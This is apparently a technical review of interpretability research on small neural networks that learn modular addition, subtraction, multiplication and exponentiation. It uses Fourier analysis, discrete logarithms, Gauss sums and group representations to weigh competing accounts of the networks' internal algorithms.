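G = Σ_i (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ_i x_i).

The result is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single frequency has all the strength.

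| Measure | Additive basis | Multiplicative basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Equivalent number of frequencies, out of 56 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies (over five times the median) | 0 | 4 |

A spectrum with only four peaks can have a Gini coefficient as low as 0.579. Four equal peaks, each 24 times as high as a flat background, would give a coefficient of 0.58 and an equivalent of 4.2 frequencies (derivation), both close to Nguyen's numbers. The coefficient stays well below 1 because the other 52 frequencies, though weak, are numerous.

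An untrained embedding would score about 0.03 in either basis (derivation), so in the additive basis the trained embedding is spread across the frequencies only slightly less evenly than random weights.

Nguyen writes that Furuta's team and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* both analyzed multiplication in the additive basis. This is wrong about *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, which put the weights in logarithmic order before applying the Fourier transform. Its constructed weights do use all frequencies, but these are already frequencies in the logarithm, so changing the basis would not make the network sparse.

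### Why a wave in the logarithm looks flat

Take a multiplicative frequency k and combine its cosine and sine into one complex number,

χ(a) = cos(2πk log a/(p − 1)) + i sin(2πk log a/(p − 1)),

with χ(0) = 0. For every nonzero a, this is a point on a circle of radius 1. Multiplying residues adds their logarithms, so χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). The strength of this wave at additive frequency m is the size of the sum

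G(m) = Σ_a χ(a) · (cos(2πma/p) + i sin(2πma/p)).

Mathematicians call this a Gauss sum. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gauss sum*, Gauss studied such sums in 1811 for the wave that is +1 on squares and −1 on non-squares. PlanetMath's *Gauss sum* states the general result that, for every prime p, G(m) has size √p at every nonzero m, as long as χ is not constant on the nonzero residues. The proof has three steps.

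1. For a nonzero m, write b = ma. As a runs through the nonzero residues, b runs through them too, in a different order. Since χ(a) = χ(b)/χ(m), the whole sum becomes G(m) = G(1)/χ(m). Dividing by χ(m) only rotates G(1), so G(m) has the same size for every nonzero m.
2. At m = 0 the sum is Σ_a χ(a). Its terms are spaced evenly around the circle and cancel, so G(0) = 0.
3. For any list of p numbers, the squared sizes of the Fourier sums add up to p times the squared sizes of the numbers (Parseval's theorem). Here that total is p(p − 1). The p − 1 nonzero frequencies share it equally, so each has a squared size of p.

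Modulo 97, a single wave in the logarithm therefore has size √97, or about 9.85, at all 96 nonzero additive frequencies. A wave in the residue itself would have size 97 at one frequency and 0 at all the others.

This result is about a cosine and a sine taken together, since either one alone gives an uneven spectrum. Take p = 7, primitive root 3 and k = 2. For the residues 1 to 6, the cosine wave has the values 1, −½, −½, −½, −½, 1, and the sine wave has the values 0, −0.87, 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, 0. The table gives their sums against the additive cosines (derivation):

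| Wave in the logarithm | Additive frequency 1 | Additive frequency 2 | Additive frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 2.37 | −0.17 | −2.20 |
| Sine | −1.18 | 2.64 | −1.47 |
| Combined size | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

The combined size is √7 in every column, so the spectrum is flat. An embedding produces this flat spectrum if it represents the cosine and sine with equal strength in perpendicular directions, so that the residues lie on a circle. If the circle is stretched into an ellipse, the spectrum has ripples. Several multiplicative frequencies in separate directions also give a flat spectrum, because their squared strengths add.

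Furuta's team could therefore measure a density of 1.0 even if their networks used only a few multiplicative frequencies (derivation). A network that used all 48 would look just as flat, so this does not prove that theirs used only a few. The reason to expect only a few is that Nguyen found four in a very similar transformer.

The argument applies only approximately to Nguyen's additive spectrum, because Nguyen left out zero and used waves that repeat every 112 residues instead of every 113. Over the whole list, the two kinds of wave drift apart by up to half a cycle at the highest frequency (derivation). This mismatch mixes neighboring frequencies, which may add to the small unevenness in the measured spectrum.

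### Where the cosine bias comes from

The values in the example modulo 7 read the same forwards and backwards because residues a and 7 − a, which is −a modulo 7, have equal values. Cosines have the same symmetry, but sines change sign between a and −a. Multiplying the list by an additive sine and summing therefore makes the contributions of a and −a cancel, so the list contains only cosines.

Whether a wave in the logarithm has this symmetry depends on whether k is even (derivation). The logarithm of −1 is (p − 1)/2, because g^((p−1)/2) squares to 1 but is not 1. Replacing a with −a therefore adds (p − 1)/2 to the logarithm and πk to the angle of the wave. If k is even, πk is a whole number of turns and the value stays the same, but if k is odd, the value changes sign. So in the additive basis, waves with even k contain only cosines, and waves with odd k contain only sines.

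A network's cosine bias then depends on how its strength is divided between even and odd key frequencies. Nguyen's network has three even key frequencies (2, 8 and 56) and one odd one (47). If all four are equally strong, the squared strength of the cosines is three times that of the sines, and the ratio that Furuta's team defined would be 1/√3, or about 0.58 (derivation). This holds for any primitive root, because relabelling never turns an even frequency into an odd one.

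The same reasoning applies to the falling ratio in the networks of Furuta and colleagues (derivation). Modulo 97 there are 24 even and 24 odd multiplicative frequencies, so a network that used all of them equally would keep a ratio near 1. A clear bias suggests that the even frequencies had more total strength than the odd ones, which happens easily when a network uses only a few frequencies.

The argument does not explain why the bias favored cosines. A network with mostly odd key frequencies would favor sines, and with only three seeds per experiment, the direction could be partly luck. The bias toward cosines could also come from zero, which Furuta's team kept in the data. An unusual row at residue 0 adds equally to all cosines and nothing to the sines, because the sine of 0 is 0. That row would have to be about seven times as long as a typical one to contribute as much to the cosines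 as all the other rows together (derivation). This is possible, since zero plays a special role in multiplication, but checking it would require examining the trained weights.

### Can the choice of basis create structure?

An analyst who tries enough orderings of a list will eventually find one that makes it look regular, so a sparse spectrum that appears only after reordering is suspect.

However, number theory fixes the logarithmic order in advance, and trained networks do learn the frequencies that belong to their task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends modular addition to any finite commutative group, a set with an operation that can always be undone and gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs. Each neuron in the trained two-layer networks learned a single frequency of the group. The nonzero residues form such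 a group under multiplication, and its frequencies are the multiplicative ones.

Logarithmic order cannot produce peaks in an untrained embedding, because independent random numbers remain independent and random in any order (derivation). It also cannot produce them from a few additive waves, because by the same Gauss sums each wave spreads evenly over the nonzero multiplicative frequencies (derivation). *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) found this contrast in weight updates, where logarithmic order raised the concentration on one frequency up to 5.9 times for multiplication but cut it to 0.2–0.3 of its value for addition.

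Measures of neuron activity need more care, because even random weights turn structured inputs into structured activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that a popular tool for splitting a language model's activity into understandable features scored similarly on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. A convincing test therefore needs comparisons with untrained networks as well as with wrong orderings.

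Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, ran such a test on 60 two-layer transformers that learned multiplication from 30% of all pairs, 20 for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113. For every neuron in the first block, Sivasankar averaged the activity over all pairs of nonzero inputs with the same product, which gives one number per possible answer. The next step was to put these numbers in logarithmic order, in natural order and in 20 random orders, and find each neuron's strongest frequency for each order.

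The score measures how far the neurons agree. If s is the share of neurons that have the most common strongest frequency, and R is the number of frequencies, then

score = (s − 1/R)/(1 − 1/R).

A score of 1 means all the neurons have the same strongest frequency. Sivasankar counted a network as organized when its score reached 0.50, and also tracked whether it stayed there for 500 steps.

Some of this agreement can appear even when the numbers are in the wrong order. In an artificial layer modulo 97 where every neuron carried the same multiplicative wave with a random phase, the score was 1.00 in logarithmic order, but typically 0.35 in natural order and 0.40 in random orders. This happens because every neuron's list is a mixture of the same two waves, so the lists still resemble one another after scrambling.

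The untrained networks turned out to matter. The table gives the score that only 5% of 200 untrained networks exceeded, and the number of trained networks, out of 20, that became organized for at least 500 steps starting before they generalized:

| Prime | Untrained: logarithmic | Untrained: natural | Untrained: random | Organized early: logarithmic | Organized early: natural | Organized early: random |
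|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.258 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| 97 | 0.238 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| 113 | 0.195 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of basis can create some apparent structure. Even before training, the scores are about four to five times as high in logarithmic order as in the other orders. Sivasankar suggests, but has not tested, that the averaging causes this, because grouping pairs by their product already builds multiplication into the measurement.

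Training added much more. The highest score for any untrained network in logarithmic order was 0.39. Among the trained networks, the score reached 0.50 in logarithmic order before it did in natural or random order in all 60 cases. When the score had to stay at or above 0.50 for 500 steps, logarithmic order still came first in 59 of the 60.

A fixed threshold favors logarithmic order, however, because its score starts higher before training. Modulo 97, the score has to rise by only 0.26 in logarithmic order, compared with 0.45 in natural order. Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison with each order's threshold set the same distance above its own untrained level. For distances from 0.10 to 0.35, logarithmic order still reached its threshold first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime, against either alternative. The small distances are the fairest test because the large ones set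 thresholds close to the highest score a wrong order can reach.

This is good evidence that training creates structure in the multiplicative basis, beyond what the choice of basis contributes. The result was less uniform when Sivasankar compared six other groups' own waves with random orders in the same way. With equal distances, the groups' own waves clearly came first for four groups and in most comparisons for a fifth, but had no clear advantage for the sixth, the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon. The networks for that group put about half their strength into patterns that the score leaves out.

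The study also measures only agreement among neurons in one layer. It does not examine the embedding, whose spectrum Furuta's team and Nguyen had disagreed about. The layer it measures may not even do most of the computation. In one earlier network trained on addition, removing the corresponding layer lowered accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88.

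An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper analyzed multiplication in misleading coordinates, averaging neuron activity over pairs with the same sum. The signal appeared late, and Sivasankar took this as a sign that early organization was specific to addition. Sivasankar has since withdrawn that conclusion.

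## What do networks learn when the modulus is not prime?

The discrete-logarithm account fails for a composite modulus. Modulo 15, both 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 give 12, so multiplying by 3 cannot be reversed, whereas adding a fixed number can always be reversed by subtracting it. If multiplying by 3 meant adding a fixed logarithm, 4 and 14 would need the same logarithm, and a network that relied on logarithms could not tell them apart.

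By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders modulo 3 and 5 together identify a residue modulo 15, and multiplication acts on each remainder separately. The residues 4 and 14 both have remainder 4 modulo 5, but their remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 2. Multiplying by 3 sets the remainder modulo 3 to zero, which erases the only difference between 4 and 14.

With a prime modulus, only multiplication by zero loses information about the other number, and a single special neuron can handle that case. With modulus 15, seven of the 15 residues share a factor with the modulus, and multiplying by any of them loses information. With modulus 165, more than half of the residues (85) do this.

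### Scoring an answer through its inverse

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes a general account of networks that learn group operations. Every element of a group has an inverse, which undoes its effect. Residues form a group under addition for every modulus, but the nonzero residues form one under multiplication only if the modulus is prime.

The account uses representations. A representation assigns each element a of the group a square matrix ρ(a), in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network then works in three steps:

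1. The embedding turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, the output weights supply the matrix of its inverse, ρ(c⁻¹). The score is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which equals the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹).

The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity element, so c gets the highest score. For addition modulo 113, ρ(a) rotates the plane by the angle 2πka/113 and the inverse of c is −c, so the trace is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113), which is twice the score in the addition mechanism.

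Chughtai and colleagues tested this on seven groups. One was addition modulo 118, a composite number. A few representations again explained at least 94% of the embeddings, in both perceptrons and transformers, so the addition mechanism does not need a prime modulus. They studied permutations of five objects most closely, and found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that matched the larger representation's ρ(ab) raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that uniform guessing among 120 answers would give (derivation).

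*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputes this explanation for permutations. The researchers found that most neurons respond to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. A network can then score c by how many cosets it shares with ab, without multiplying any matrices. The researchers proved that this count also correlates with the traces. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value in 128 trained networks, the loss fell, as the coset explanation predicts.

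In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later found that the representation matrices permute a small set of vectors stored in the weights, which both teams had missed. They used this structure to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy in a third of the time it takes to test every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks on permutations of five objects, while the two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Scores that resemble traces are therefore weak evidence about how a network computes them.

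All three explanations assume a group. Modulo 15, step 3 fails for c = 12, because every multiple of 12 leaves a remainder that is a multiple of 3, so the remainder is never 1. The problem already appears in step 1 (derivation). Since 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 are equal modulo 15, ρ(4)ρ(3) = ρ(14)ρ(3). If ρ(3) has an inverse matrix, multiplying by it gives ρ(4) = ρ(14), so the representation does not distinguish 4 from 14.

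### A separate group for each common factor

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that a network can still use inverses if it splits the residues into classes. Each class contains the residues with the same greatest common divisor with the modulus n. Modulo 15 there are four:

| Common divisor with 15 | Residues | Local identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14 | 1 |
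| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 5, 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

If n is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it, every class is a group under multiplication modulo n. Modulo 15, for example, the identity of the class {3, 6, 9, 12} is 6, because multiplying any member by 6 leaves it unchanged (6 · 9 = 54, which has remainder 9). Each member also has a local inverse in the class, and their product is 6 rather than 1. In general, the class with common divisor d behaves like the residues modulo n/d that share no factor with n/d, so the class of 3 behaves like 1, 2, 3 and 4 modulo 5.

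Chen and colleagues suggest that the network works in two phases. It first computes the class of the product, which depends only on the classes of a and b. It then scores each candidate c in that class by the trace of ρ(abc′), where c′ is the local inverse of c and ρ is a representation of the class.

For 4 · 3, the factors have common divisors 1 and 3 with 15, so the product belongs to the class of 3. Powers of 3 run through this class in the order 3, 9, 12, 6, which gives its members the logarithms 1, 2, 3 and 0. The table scores all four candidates with a single wave of frequency 1 in this logarithm (derivation):

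| Candidate c | Local inverse c′ | 4 · 3 · c′ modulo 15 | Logarithm of that | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The right answer, 12, has the local inverse 3, and 4 · 3 · 3 = 36 reduces to the local identity 6. So 12 gets the highest score, even though it has no inverse among the residues as a whole.

The factor 4 lies outside the class, but multiplying it by the local identity, 6, moves it inside (derivation). Modulo 15, 6 · 4 and 6 · 14 both equal 9, so 4 and 14 become the same member. Then 9 · 3 = 27, which leaves 12, and the logarithms of 9 and 3 add up to the logarithm of 12, as 2 + 1 = 3. The discrete-logarithm account therefore still works within each class, after multiplying by the local identity discards information that cannot affect the product.

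### Inside a transformer trained modulo 165

Chen and colleagues looked for these classes in a transformer with the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues' adder. They trained it on 30% of all pairs modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11), and it grokked.

For each class, Chen and colleagues sorted the rows of the embedding by logarithms and applied the Fourier transform. Half of the classes need several logarithms. For example, a residue that shares no factor with 165 has a logarithm modulo 3, another modulo 5 and another modulo 11, so a frequency for that class is a list of three whole numbers. The results for the eight classes follow, though they gave no key frequencies for the three smallest.

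| Common divisor with 165 | Members | Local identity | Key frequencies | Variance of embedding explained | Variance of scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 111 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 121 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 45 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | 66 | – | – | 80.2% |
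| 55 | 2 | 55 | – | – | 99.4% |
| 165 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

The embedding results are most impressive for the large classes. If all frequencies were equally strong, 8 of 79 would explain only about 10% of the variance, while 4 of 7 would explain 57% (derivation).

The numbers of key frequencies follow a pattern that Chen and colleagues don't point out (derivation). Suppose the network uses 1 frequency for the logarithm modulo 3, 3 for the one modulo 5, and 4 for the one modulo 11. The class with common divisor 1 has all three logarithms, so it should have 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 key frequencies. Multiples of 3 have no logarithm modulo 3, which leaves 3 + 4 = 7. The same reasoning gives 5 for the multiples of 5, 4 for the multiples of 11 and 4 for the multiples of 15, so all five counts match.

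This suggests that the classes share their waves. Chen and colleagues reached the same view from the spectra, in which the classes with common divisors 3 and 5 use identical frequencies for their shared logarithm modulo 11. They call this atomic factorization. The network may therefore be doing three small multiplications in parallel, modulo 3, 5 and 11, and handling zero separately in each (derivation). If so, it would not need to choose among eight separate groups before scoring, and the classes would still be visible in its embedding.

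The main evidence for the choosing phase comes from attention patterns. A transformer's attention layer has several heads, each of which controls how much information it takes from each input. Chen and colleagues plotted how strongly each of the four heads attends to a for every pair of inputs, with the residues sorted by class. The plot for head 0 has blocks whose edges follow the class boundaries. The plots for the other three have finer periodic patterns within the classes.

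Head 0 also writes almost entirely to eight of its 32 possible directions, which carry over 99.9% of the strength of its output weights. These directions line up with the embedding of each class in about as many dimensions as the class has key frequencies, such as eight for the largest class and seven for the multiples of 3.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as head 0 sending each product to the right class. The blocks show that attention depends on the inputs' classes, but not that the network uses this to find the answer's class. Chen and colleagues also trained a perceptron without attention, and it generalized sooner and performed equally well, so the task does not require an attention head. They suspect that the perceptron can sort the products itself because it receives the two embeddings side by side.

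For the scoring phase, the team built artificial scores from the traces, using only the key frequencies found in the embedding, and fitted them to the network's real scores (last column of the table). The results are hard to compare across classes. The class of 55 has only two members, so the gap between their scores is all there is to explain, and a fit of 99.4% means little (derivation). The fits are weakest for the two largest classes, which contain the products of 53% of all pairs (derivation). Chen and colleagues think that distortions of the waves or corrections for particular classes could account for what the fits leave unexplained.

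The fits also compare candidates only within the correct class, so they do not test how the network rejects answers from other classes. The dispute about permutations is another reason for caution, because the network's scores there matched traces but the network may have computed those scores in another way.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence is correlational, and they plan to delete or replace parts of the network. Deleting the waves for the logarithm modulo 11 could separate the two readings. If the classes share these waves, the network should get the remainder modulo 11 wrong in every class but still get the remainders modulo 3 and 5 right (derivation).

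Chen and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they also trained networks on the moduli 113, 143 and 154 with several random seeds. The key frequencies changed from seed to seed, but the blocks in the attention and the neurons remained. Across ten seeds for each modulus, an average of 10 to 11 dimensions out of 128 explained 95% of the variance in the embedding.

### Moduli divisible by a square

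Chen and colleagues' account covers only square-free moduli, which make up about 61% of whole numbers. Modulo 9, for example, the class of numbers whose greatest common divisor with 9 is 3 consists of 3 and 6. The products 3 · 3, 3 · 6 and 6 · 6 are all multiples of 9, so they equal zero modulo 9 (derivation). The class therefore has no identity or inverses, so it isn't a group that a network could be scored against. Modulo 12, the product 2 · 2 = 4 also falls outside the class of its factors, because the greatest common divisor with 12 is 2 for 2 and 4 for 4.

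Networks can learn some operations that don't form a group. In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026) trained networks to multiply lists of numbers under many different rules, including ones with no identity and ones where moving the brackets can change the result. A perceptron grokked the multiplication of complex numbers a + bi whose parts are residues modulo 7. Every nonzero number in this system has an inverse. If the rule i² = −1 is changed to i² = 1, some nonzero numbers no longer have one, because (1 + i)(1 − i) is then zero (derivation). Notsawo and colleagues made single changes of this kind and measured the effect on the delay before generalization. Across their experiments, the algebraic properties of the rule influenced both the delay and the number of examples the networks needed.

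### Exponentiation is multiplication in disguise

Composite moduli also matter for powers modulo a prime. Let p be a prime with primitive root g, and write a as g^(log a). Then

a^b = g^(b · log a), so log(a^b) = b · log a modulo p − 1.

Computing a^b therefore amounts to multiplying log a by b modulo p − 1 (derivation). For every prime above 3, p − 1 is even and larger than 2, so this modulus is composite.

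With 3 as the primitive root modulo 7, the logarithm of 5 is 5. To compute 5⁴, we multiply this logarithm by 4 to get 20, which leaves 2 modulo 6. The residue with logarithm 2 is 2, which matches direct calculation, since 5⁴ = 625 leaves 2 modulo 7. Information is lost here too when the base is 2, because its logarithm, 2, shares a factor with 6, so 2¹ and 2⁴ both leave 2.

This multiplication uses the logarithm of the base a but the exponent b itself. To do it by adding, a network would need logarithms of b and of log a, taken modulo the prime factors of p − 1 (derivation). A transformer that uses the same embedding for both positions would have to store two unrelated sets of waves for every number.

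Nguyen reports that a small transformer with two layers reached 100% accuracy on a^b modulo 41, but has not yet worked out how. Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain this as it stands, because 41 − 1 = 40 is divisible by 4.

In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained four-layer transformers on a harder version of the task. The inputs were a, b and the modulus, with a and b up to a million and moduli from 1 to 100. They wrote each number in base 1,000 to avoid needing a million separate symbols.

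The choice of training examples made the largest difference. When the team drew a and b uniformly, nearly all the numbers were large, and accuracy reached only 13% on a test set with evenly spread answers. Drawing small numbers far more often raised accuracy to 80%.

Accuracy also rose in jumps, one family of moduli at a time. Between passes 1,725 and 1,750, it climbed from about 20% to 100% for all the multiples of 23 up to 100 (23, 46, 69 and 92). The Chinese remainder theorem may explain this (derivation). The answer modulo 69 follows from the answers modulo 3 and 23, and the answer modulo 92 from those modulo 4 and 23. The network had learned the moduli 4, 12 and 15 within its first 100 passes, so it could probably already handle the small factors. Learning 23 would then have given it what it needed for all four moduli.

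The network may thus split a composite modulus into its factors, much as the transformer trained modulo 165 seems to. This explanation fits another observed family, the multiples of 39, less well. They also improved together, but if 13 had been the missing factor, 13, 26, 52, 65 and 91 should have improved too.

The team did not find the mechanism inside the network. They colored plots of the embedding by parity, lowest prime factor, primitive roots and several other properties, and saw no clear clusters after the jump. The embedding could still contain waves, because these plots showed only the two or three strongest directions and did not sort the numbers by logarithm (derivation).

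Africa and colleagues found a circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with outputs from other inputs. The heads of the final layer alone matched the accuracy of the whole network. But they report this only for cases where a^b is smaller than the modulus, so the network has no remainder to compute. With moduli up to 100, only 15 powers qualify if both the base and the exponent are at least 2 (derivation). A network could memorize those, so the circuit is weak evidence of how it computes remainders.

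## Is subtraction the addition mechanism with a sign changed?

Subtracting b is the same as adding −b. Modulo 7, for example, subtracting 2 is the same as adding 5. A network could therefore subtract by replacing b with −b and then using the addition mechanism. This almost certainly works for perceptrons. Transformers are harder to judge, because they use the same embedding for both numbers, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* suggests that they subtract by a very different algorithm. The evidence for a different algorithm is weak, and most of it fits a change of sign equally well.

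### The phase condition for subtraction

Each squaring neuron in Gromov's perceptron produces a wave in a − b as well as one in a + b, and the condition φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ keeps the wave in a + b. To keep the wave in a − b instead, the condition becomes

φ₁ − φ₂ = φ₃.

The table gives the leftover phases of the four strongest waves that depend on both inputs (derivation):

| Wave in | Leftover phase if φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ | Leftover phase if φ₃ = φ₁ − φ₂ |
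|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 0 | 2φ₂ |
| a − b − c | −2φ₂ | 0 |
| a + b + c | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ | 2φ₁ |
| a − b + c | 2φ₁ | 2φ₁ − 2φ₂ |

With the new condition, the wave in a − b − c adds up across the neurons, while the wave in a + b − c and all the others mostly cancel.

Setting f₂(b) = −b in Gromov's general formula for sums f₁(a) + f₂(b) gives the same network. The subtracting network's weight for b, cos(ωb + φ₂), equals cos(ω(−b) − φ₂), which is an adding network's weight for −b with the sign of φ₂ reversed. Because φ₂ is random, reversing its sign makes no difference on average, so the two constructions are equally accurate at every width (derivation).

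The same reasoning applies to trained perceptrons with one-hot inputs (derivation). A perceptron has separate weights for its second input, so renaming each second input b as −b turns the subtraction table into the addition table. Every outcome of training therefore has the same probability for both tasks, as it does for multiplication modulo 113 and addition modulo 112. Unlike the renaming in that case, this one includes zero and keeps the modulus the same.

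The striped blocks that Mallinar and colleagues found for addition and subtraction fit this. They use "circulant" for blocks whose entries are constant along either the diagonals or the antidiagonals, which run the other way. Renaming b as −b turns one kind into the other, so the two tasks should produce mirror-image stripes (derivation).

Their theory contains the same reversal. They proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices, trained on the whole table, subtracts using a Fourier algorithm. The same proof works for addition if the order of the matrices' rows is reversed. Reversal sends row i to row p − 1 − i, which is −i shifted by one place (derivation). The theorem uses a separate matrix for each possible answer, whereas the machines in the experiments learned a single matrix for all of them. It therefore shows that the two algorithms are related by this reversal, but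 not that training must produce either one.

### How a transformer can tell a from b

The renaming argument fails for a transformer with a shared embedding, because renaming the second 5 would rename the first one too.

A network must distinguish the positions of its two inputs to subtract, but not to add, since a + b = b + a. A network that ignored order would give the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a), so on subtraction it could get at most one of them right unless a = b. Modulo 97, its accuracy could not exceed 50.5% (derivation).

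The change needed is small, however (derivation). On the circle for one frequency, the point for −b is the mirror image of the point for b, because

cos(−ωb) = cos(ωb) and sin(−ωb) = −sin(ωb).

A transformer that adds would subtract instead if its attention layer reversed the sign of b's sine. Its hidden neurons and output weights could stay the same.

In a transformer with position vectors, one attention head can attend to the first number and copy its cosine and sine, while another attends to the second number and flips the sign of its sine. The heads can do this because the position vectors let each one attend to a particular position. If attention were fixed and equal for both positions, the position vectors would only add a constant to the result.

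Furuta and colleagues' transformers have no position vectors, but the order of the symbols still matters because the network produces its answer at the last one, b. The vector for a reaches the hidden neurons only through the attention layer. The vector for b also reaches them through a skip connection, which adds it to the attention layer's output.

This difference is enough for subtraction, even if attention gives both numbers equal weight (derivation):

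1. The attention layer writes cos(ωa) + cos(ωb) in a direction that the embedding does not use.
2. It also writes −½ sin(ωa) − ½ sin(ωb) in the direction that the embedding uses for sines.
3. The skip connection adds sin(ωb) in that same direction, which leaves ½ sin(ωb) − ½ sin(ωa).

The sines of a and b now have opposite signs, while their cosines have the same sign. The skip connection also carries a separate copy of cos(ωb), which the hidden neurons can ignore. The network can then combine −a and b as it would in addition, and the output weights can reverse the sign of the result to give a − b.

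Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, reached a similar conclusion from a general theorem. They write addition as ψ(φ(a) + φ(b)), where φ transforms each number alone and ψ turns the sum into an answer. To extend this to subtraction, they rewrite c = a − b as b + c = a and solve for c, which gives

a − b = ψ(φ(a) − φ(b)).

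Subtraction uses the same φ and ψ as addition. The paper identifies φ with a transformer's embedding, ψ with its final output layer, and the step between them with its body, so the minus sign belongs in the body. This shows that a solution with the same embedding and output layer as addition exists, but not that training finds it.

### Why the output weights favor cosines

Furuta and colleagues compared networks trained on addition and subtraction modulo 97. The embedding for subtraction was sparse, much like the one for addition, with a few strong frequencies and no lasting preference for cosines or sines. The neuron-logit map for subtraction was also sparse, but its cosines were stronger than its sines, and the scores showed a similar bias. The team suggested that this asymmetry may represent the fact that a − b differs from b − a.

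Cosines alone cannot distinguish a − b from b − a (derivation). The two answers are negatives of each other, and a cosine takes the same value at c and −c, so both answers would always have equal scores. The weaker sine components, or another path to the output, must therefore separate them.

The phase condition explains the bias better (derivation). The output phase of a subtracting neuron is φ₁ − φ₂, the difference between the phases with which it receives a and b. If those phases are equal, the output phase is zero and the neuron's output weights form a pure cosine. A shared embedding makes similar phases likely, unless the attention layer treats the two numbers very differently. For example, if φ₁ − φ₂ were spread evenly between −45° and 45°, the vector of sine coefficients in the neuron-logit map would be about 0.47 times as long as the vector of cosine coefficients.

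This also explains why the bias appears in the output weights and not in the embedding. Adding the same number s to both a and b leaves a − b unchanged. The crests of the embedding's waves can therefore all move together without affecting the task, so on average neither cosines nor sines should dominate there. Because the answer stays fixed, the crests of the output waves cannot move with them. For addition, the same shift moves the answer by 2s, so the output crests can move too. A cosine bias in subtraction's output weights is therefore compatible with the addition mechanism, although nobody seems to have measured the phase differences that would test this.

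Furuta and colleagues also report a second difference. They split the scores into the part at the key frequencies, the part at all other frequencies, and a remainder that their frequency components did not capture. They then measured the loss with some of these parts removed:

| Parts of the scores kept | Loss for addition | Loss for subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
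| Key frequencies only | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and remainder | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The key frequencies are enough for addition, where removing the rest even helps, but they are not enough for subtraction. The team concluded that a subtracting network keeps useful information at all frequencies and in the remainder.

The key frequencies may narrow the answer down to a − b and b − a, with the remainder supplying the sign (derivation). They gave a loss of 0.71 on their own, close to the average loss of 0.69 for a network that gave these two answers equal probability and all others none. The other frequencies must also contain a little information about the sign, because adding them lowered the loss to 0.56, which is impossible if the two candidates always tie.

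If so, the remainder could contain ordinary waves in sin(ω(a − b)) that the analysis did not count as frequency components. This is a guess, because Furuta and colleagues do not specify which products of waves they counted. Checking it would require tracking the cosine and sine of a − b through the network separately, as Nanda and colleagues did for a + b. No published study appears to have done this for a transformer that subtracts.

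### What the frozen-module test shows

The strongest claim for a different algorithm comes from a test of whether parts of one trained network work in another. Furuta and colleagues trained a network on one operation until it grokked. They then copied either its embedding or its body (all the weights between the embedding and the output table) into a new network, froze the copied weights, and trained the rest on a second operation. They used the same random seed for both networks and tried training fractions from 30% to 90%.

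Copying the embedding from a network trained on addition sped up learning subtraction, and vice versa. The speedup matters more than whether the network groks, because networks can grok both operations even with a frozen random embedding.

By contrast, a body trained on subtraction did not help with addition, multiplication or even subtraction itself, and bodies trained on addition or multiplication did not help with subtraction. Furuta and colleagues inferred that addition and subtraction have similar embeddings but significantly different algorithms.

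Subtraction's body failed on its own task, which undermines this inference. The frozen body had already worked perfectly with one embedding and one output table, so a solution using the same algorithm existed, but the new network did not reach it within 300,000 steps. The test can therefore fail because of optimization difficulty even when the algorithms are identical, so its other failures are weak evidence that the algorithms differ.

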